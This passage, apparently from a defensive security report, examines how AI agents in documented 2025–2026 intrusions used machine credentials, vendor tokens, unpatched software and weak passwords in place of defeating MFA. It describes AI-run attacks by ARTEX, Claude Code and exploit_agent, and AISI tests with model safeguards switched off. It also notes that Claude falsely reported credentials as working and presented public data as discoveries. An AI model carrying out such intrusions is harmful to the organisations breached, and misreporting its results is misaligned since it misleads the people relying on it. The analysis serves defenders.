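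At least one system found 63 of the 132 flaws, or 48%, with an average of 12 attempts per flaw. If every attempt had the same independent 14.6% chance of success, 12 attempts per flaw would have found about 85% of them. The flaws evidently differ a lot in difficulty, so an attacker who keeps trying will find the easier ones but may never find the others.

These rates are an uncertain guide to attacks on second factors. The 2025 result is old for this field, and stronger models would probably do better. The rules for a second factor are also easier to guess than most business rules. A login code should go only to the account's owner on any website, whereas an agent has to learn who may approve an invoice at a particular company. On the other hand, every benchmark task contains a known flaw, while many real login systems may have none that an agent could find.

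### What an autonomous agent would need

To exploit most of these errors, an agent would need a working password and a service with the flaw. The remaining work is analysis and testing, which suits software well. The agent can read the code that a site sends to browsers, guess what the server fails to check, and test the guess. The server's response often shows within seconds whether the guess was right. The attack relies on a developer's mistake, which may be years old, and does not require a user to open a link, believe a caller or approve a prompt.

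Even an ordinary script can guess codes if the service sets no effective limit on attempts. An agent with access to the user's mailbox can complete account recovery alone if the site removes the second factor automatically through an emailed link. If a support team handles the request, the agent can write the emails, but an employee has to approve the change.

A server that properly ties codes to accounts will reject a code sent for the wrong account however often the agent tries, whereas repeated requests can wear a person down. Defenders can also run the same kind of agent on their own login system, with the advantage of having the system's source code. A fix on the server then protects every account at once, as Microsoft's did in 2024, without customers having to do anything.

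## Credentials no second factor protects, and the AI intrusions that used them

A program that backs up a company's email every night logs in with a machine credential, because nobody is there to approve a prompt on a phone. The service doesn't require a second factor for that credential, so an intruder who copies it doesn't need to find a flaw in the second-factor check.

Attackers stole machine credentials long before they had AI agents. But the work suits agents well, because software can find out almost immediately whether a stolen key grants access to anything.

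### Why software can't answer a push prompt

A push prompt relies on a person who knows whether they just tried to log in, so a program that approved every prompt automatically would add no protection.

A company could give the program the secret key that an authenticator app uses, so that it could compute a valid one-time code at every login. But the program must keep that key somewhere it can read, usually on the same machine as the password. An intruder who can copy the password can probably copy the key too, so the key would work like a longer password.

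Special hardware protects keys better, because a chip can sign a login without releasing the key. But, as with tokens tied to a device, an intruder who controls the machine can still make the chip sign, and the signature doesn't show that a person wanted the login.

| Machine credential | Typical use | What a stolen copy allows |
|---|---|---|
| API key | A program calls a cloud or AI service | Use of the service until somebody cancels the key |
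| App token | One company's app reads a customer's data in another company's service | Access to whatever the customer approved |
| Service principal credential | An app logs in to Microsoft's cloud under its own identity | New access tokens, without any user |
| SSH key | A script logs in to a server | Commands on that server, with the script's permissions |

The older mail protocols described earlier don't support a second factor, so they leave a similar gap for people's accounts. Companies often keep them for office scanners and old programs that send email. Microsoft began switching off password-only access to its hosted mail service in October 2022 but left an exception for sending mail over SMTP. An organisation that needs the exception can limit it to the accounts that those scanners and programs use, so a stolen employee password doesn't work over SMTP.

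### What protects a machine credential instead

| Protection | What it limits | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Who can get the credential | Somebody leaves it in code, a log or a settings file |
| Narrow permissions | What the credential opens | Some jobs, such as backup, need wide access |
| Short life | How long a copy works | The thief also has whatever renews it |
| Limits on where it works | Which machines or networks can use it | The intruder works from an approved machine |

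Carelessness often exposes credentials. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) describes attacks with ARTEX, an open-source set of AI agents that its developer published for authorised security testing. The entry points it lists include administrator passwords that developers had written into the JavaScript a website sends to every visitor.

Narrow permissions reduce the damage after a credential is compromised. Microsoft (2026) describes an intruder, Storm-2949, who had taken over employees' accounts and tried to add a new credential to an app's service principal. That would have given the intruder a login that didn't depend on the employees' accounts. The attempt failed because the intruder lacked the necessary permissions, so the intruder went back to deceiving people and took over three more user accounts. In some ARTEX intrusions, however,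 the attackers added credentials to existing apps. Resetting an employee's password or second factor doesn't remove these credentials.

Short-lived keys are safer for the same reason as short-lived session tokens. An attacker who finds a leaked key a day later can't use it if it expired after an hour, but can almost certainly use one that lasts a year. Companies still keep keys for years, partly because replacing one can break a forgotten program that depends on it. The FBI reports that attackers in one ARTEX intrusion forged an administrator's token with authentication keys that the owner had not replaced.

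Restricting where a credential works comes closest to a second factor, because the secret alone is no longer enough to gain access. For instance, a bank could accept a payroll program's key only from the company's own servers. A thief who copied the key could not use it from anywhere else, but could still use it after breaking into those servers.

### One vendor's tokens, many customers' data

Even a company that protects its own keys well depends on how its suppliers protect theirs. In August 2025 attackers stole customer records from hundreds of companies' Salesforce databases through Drift, a chat tool owned by the sales software company Salesloft. Google's threat researchers described the theft that month in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*.

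Customers had connected Drift to Salesforce so that Drift could record conversations with potential buyers. Each connection gave Drift tokens for that customer's data. The attackers had got into Salesloft's code repository months earlier and later reached Drift's cloud systems, where they took the tokens. From August 8 they used the tokens to export records from one customer after another. The tokens were valid and came from an app that each customer had approved, so Salesforce had no reason to ask for a second factor. The exports would have worked even if every employee at the victim companies had used a passkey.

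The attackers then searched the exported records for cloud keys and passwords, which customers sometimes paste into support requests. One vendor's tokens could therefore lead attackers to more machine credentials at other companies. On August 20, 12 days after the exports began, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens, which closed all the connections at once.

The compromise of Klue in June 2026 followed the same pattern, with one integration's tokens giving access to many customers' data. A third case, in October 2026, involved AI agents and left a more detailed record of the logins.

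### ConnectWise in October 2026

ConnectWise sells a service, formerly called SkyKick, that backs up customers' Microsoft 365 data. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) attributes the attack on this service to Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state, and says the group used ARTEX to speed up the operation.

According to Todd, in *FBI ARTEX Alert*, the group first tried people's accounts, spraying passwords at 327 of them in eight organisations between October 10 and 14. Microsoft logged more than 151,000 failed logins, about 460 per account, and no successful ones. Wrong passwords never reach the second factor, so these failures provide little evidence about MFA.

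The method that worked began on October 15 and needed no user's password. The attackers had credentials for ConnectWise apps that customers had already approved, and they logged in as those apps, according to findings from the security company Huntress reported in IntelFusions' *Stolen ConnectWise backup credential opens 162 M365 tenants* (2026). By the evening of October 16, Huntress had confirmed unauthorised logins in 162 tenants, each one organisation's separate area in Microsoft's cloud.

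The backup app could read mailboxes, files, Teams data and staff directories, and could write to them to restore lost data. It proved its identity to Microsoft with a signed statement. This credential belonged to ConnectWise, so customers could not have leaked or replaced it, and could only disable the app.

Narrower permissions would have been hard to arrange, because backup software has to read the data it copies. But ConnectWise could in principle use one credential to copy data and a second, normally disabled, to restore it. Someone who stole the first could still read everything but couldn't change it.

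Restricting where the app could log in from looks more promising. The logins came from a commercial hosting company, whereas the app's normal traffic came from private addresses in Microsoft's cloud. A rule that accepted the app only from its usual network would have blocked those logins. But customers may not have been able to set such a rule, because in 2025 Microsoft's location rules for apps covered only those an organisation had registered itself, not a vendor's apps.

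It is unclear how many organisations the attackers entered. The FBI says the compromise "enabled access" to more than 2,250 tenants. Kapko (2026), in *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group*, quotes Microsoft as saying the group could "reach" that many at 2,900 login attempts a minute, but reaching a tenant may mean only trying to log in. Huntress's count of 162 from the first two days is a firm minimum.

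Even 162 is a lot for one vendor's credentials. In the sample of leaked passwords that Meyer and colleagues studied, attackers got into 1.44% of the MFA accounts whose passwords they had. At that rate they would need about 11,250 working passwords to enter 162 accounts:

162 / 0.0144 = 11,250

Each of those accounts would normally give access to one person's mail and files, while the backup app could read a whole organisation's. A vendor's credential is much harder to find than a leaked password, but once an attacker has it, MFA on customers' accounts doesn't reduce its value.

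Many companies would not have noticed the logins. Collin Hogue-Spears of the security company Black Duck told Todd that Microsoft's service records logins by apps separately from logins by people, so a team that checks only staff logins would miss those by apps. The FBI tells companies to review both successful and failed app logins. It also advises disabling a suspect app before considering deletion, which can destroy evidence.

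### Anthropic's 2025 espionage case

Before ARTEX existed, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group (*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, November 2025). The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about 30 organisations and got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that AI agents did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign.

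One of those decisions was whether to use the stolen credentials to go further into a network. After a person approved, Claude searched internal services for credentials, took certificates from configuration files, and tested what it found against databases, internal interfaces and software repositories. It worked out for itself which credential opened which system. Software normally logs in to systems like these with a password, key or certificate alone. Anthropic describes no case where the agents had to get past a second factor.

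Claude also sometimes reported credentials that did not work and presented public information as a discovery. Anthropic regarded these errors as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Non-working credentials are a fairly small obstacle, because a second program can test each reported credential and discard those that fail.

Outside researchers disputed how much the case showed. Kevin Beaumont, an independent security researcher, objected that the attackers had invented nothing new. Dan Tentler of the security company Phobos Group doubted that attackers could get so much more out of the models than everyone else did. Others complained that Anthropic had published no internet addresses, file signatures or similar details that defenders could check against their own logs.

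Later cases have largely resolved Tentler's doubt about what models can do. The complaint about evidence is still valid, because only Anthropic could see the sessions behind the 80% to 90% figure. That figure also measures the amount of work rather than its importance. A person who decides whether to use stolen credentials makes few decisions but controls whether the intrusion continues.

### Thousands of credentials in under six hours

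In September 2026 Google described an intrusion from the second quarter of that year. Riley (2026) reports in *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* that a criminal, apparently after money, broke into an organisation's cloud systems. There the attacker combined an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of written instructions into a system that scanned other organisations for weaknesses and collected credentials. CyberInsider reports that the agents fixed errors and changed internet addresses without continuous human input. The attacker built and launched the operation in less than six hours, and it compromised thousands of credentials.

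Google calls them "third-party credentials" without specifying whether they were passwords, API keys, session tokens or a mixture, and the published reports do not mention a second factor. The count therefore measures how many credentials the agents collected, not how many accounts they could open. If most were passwords for accounts with MFA, few would have worked by themselves, but if most were cloud keys, nearly all could have worked until their owners revoked them.

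Even 2,000 credentials in six hours is more than five a minute. The agents also worked from the first victim's cloud, so their traffic came from a legitimate organisation's addresses. This could get past a rule that blocks suspicious addresses, but not one that accepts a key only from a single approved network.

Google found clearer evidence about machine credentials on a separate server that attackers had left exposed. According to CyberInsider, the server ran a system called Recon that could sort and check more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including credentials for cloud and AI services. Checking matters because a large collection always contains keys that have expired or been cancelled.

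Criminals also use malware to collect developers' keys. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) describes how a group called TeamPCP tampered with software packages that programmers download. The altered packages installed programs that stole cloud and developer credentials, which the group sold or shared with extortion gangs. MFA training would not have taught developers to avoid these packages.

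Some attackers use stolen credentials to get computing power. The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* summarises another intrusion, in which an attacker used a leaked token for the code-hosting service GitHub to set up AI services and powerful computers in the victim's cloud. Attackers can therefore use a stolen machine credential to run the models for their next attack at the victim's expense.

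### Agent frameworks in live intrusions

By autumn 2026, attackers could use ready-made agent frameworks instead of assembling such a system themselves. Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), published on October 30, describes recent intrusions in which attackers used these frameworks to automate much of the work, and advises companies on how to respond.

The FBI says attackers were using ARTEX by August 2026, a month after its release. A user states a goal in ordinary language, and ARTEX's agents divide it into tasks and carry them out with an outside provider's model. Some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours. In attacks on South Korean financial institutions, the intruders took personal information on about 67,000 people. The developer withdrew ARTEX in October, but copies remained available, and researchers found more than 1,600 exposed control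 panels in early November.

ARTEX handles cloud credentials much as Claude did in 2025, but with less supervision. The FBI says the agents automatically worked out what stolen Azure keys and service principals could do, using checks that each took less than a second. A person would need far longer to read every key's permissions.

Other entries in the FBI's list bypass MFA without a stolen credential. In a single sign-on system, the login service checks the user's password and second factor, then sends the application a signed statement that the user has passed. Some applications accepted unsigned statements, so an intruder could write one and skip both checks. Other applications had interfaces that required no login.

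MFA would have helped with some of the rest. Attackers used stolen VPN settings, leaked passwords and weak administrator passwords, which might not have been enough to log in if a second factor had been required. Penligent, a security company, cites a stronger example from Amazon Web Services, in which an attacker with AI tools got into FortiGate firewalls in more than 55 countries. The attacker got in through login pages that were open to the internet and had weak passwords and no second factor, without exploiting any flaw in the firewalls.

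In November Google said its analysts had found what they believe is the first attack that AI ran from start to finish (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). The system, exploit_agent, compares widely used web software before and after each security update, identifies the flaw the update fixed, and attacks sites that have not installed it. Data on the attackers' server pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites.

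As recently as September, Google said it had seen no fully autonomous attacks of this kind on real targets. The two reports cover different periods, so they don't conflict. The November evidence came from an exposed server that held the tools and stolen data, and a person had still set up the system and supplied its access keys. "Fully automated" refers to the path from a software update to an intrusion, and people still chose the purpose.

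The main system relied on unpatched software, so it didn't go through a login page. The server also held scripts for guessing passwords, and a second factor would help against those. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) quotes Google's view that "the mechanics of the intrusions remain the same", with compromised credentials and unpatched systems as examples.

In July 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and used credentials for the company's cloud services and server clusters. Software uses such credentials to manage machines, so they work without a person answering a second-factor prompt.

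| Intrusion | Credentials or way in | Second factor in the way? |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Certificates and other credentials from internal systems | None described |
| Six-hour case, 2026 | Thousands of "third-party credentials" | Not stated |
| ConnectWise, password spraying | Guessed passwords for people's accounts | Not reached with a wrong password |
| ConnectWise, app logins | A vendor's app credentials | No |
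| FortiGate firewalls | Weak passwords | No |
| exploit_agent | Mainly unpatched software flaws | No login needed |

None of these cases shows an agent getting past a second factor that worked as intended. In Kennedy's unverified account of a breach in November, a software flaw let the agents bypass the second factor. Like other breach data, the cases mostly leave out failed attempts, and an agent that fails at an MFA prompt may move on to another target. Still, they suggest that agents have had plenty of targets without having to defeat a working second factor.

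They also help to explain why Mandiant wrote in *M-Trends 2026* that it did not consider 2025 the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI. Mandiant based this on its 2025 investigations, which predate the release of ARTEX. If "direct result" means that the intrusion could not have happened without AI, Anthropic's case from that year is compatible with Mandiant's statement, because people could have tested the same certificates more slowly.

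By that strict standard, most of the 2026 cases would not count either. An ordinary script could have entered the same tenants with a vendor's stolen credential, and Huntress thought the logins looked like the work of a script with a list of targets. AI let attackers find such openings faster and more cheaply. For a defender with three hours to respond, that may matter more than whether AI was necessary.

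### The UK's test on a hardened network

Real intrusions rarely show what an agent could have done against better defences. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tried to measure this on Zero Energy, a simulated company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models compromised the network without human help in every completed run. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did so.

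AISI had not planted a way in, so the models had to find weaknesses its staff did not know about. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Based on that result, its true success rate under the same conditions is probably at least about 78%. The median cost was $168, low enough for an attacker to try many companies.

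Those conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make them refuse such work. Nobody was defending the network, so noisy activity had no consequences. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended.

Companies usually ask for a second factor when somebody first logs in from outside, so an intruder who starts with some access may already be past that check. AISI's introduction mentions "stronger security controls" than in its earlier test but doesn't name them, so they may or may not include MFA.

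If the network had no second factor, the result is strong evidence that the models can break into a hardened network, but no evidence about whether they can get past MFA. If it had one, the models must have passed it or found a way around it, and how they did so would matter more than the success rate. They may have used a flaw in the server, which software could exploit alone, or a stored key, which would be one of the machine credentials described above.

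A test of how much MFA hinders AI intrusions would run the same models on two copies of a network, one with phishing-resistant MFA on every login by a person and one without. If the models succeeded about as often on both, they were probably relying on software flaws and machine credentials. The test would also need simulated employees who sometimes approve a false prompt, because without them it would leave out most of the documented ways past MFA.

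### What an autonomous agent would need

An agent would need a machine credential that still works and has useful permissions. It might find one in published code, in stolen data, on a machine it had entered through a software flaw, or at a vendor. In most of these cases, a person made a mistake earlier by leaving a key where others could read it or giving it too much access, but nobody has to make a new mistake during the attack.

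Software can do all the remaining work. It can recognise a key by its format, test it, list what it gives access to, copy the data and search it for more keys. None of these steps requires persuading anyone or having a phone number, a voice or a face. ARTEX already does several of them in real intrusions.

The agent fails if the key has expired, its owner has cancelled it, or the service accepts it only from a machine or network the agent doesn't control. A key with narrow permissions may work but not give access to anything useful. The agent could then look for another key or, as Storm-2949 did, go back to people's accounts, where it would face MFA again.
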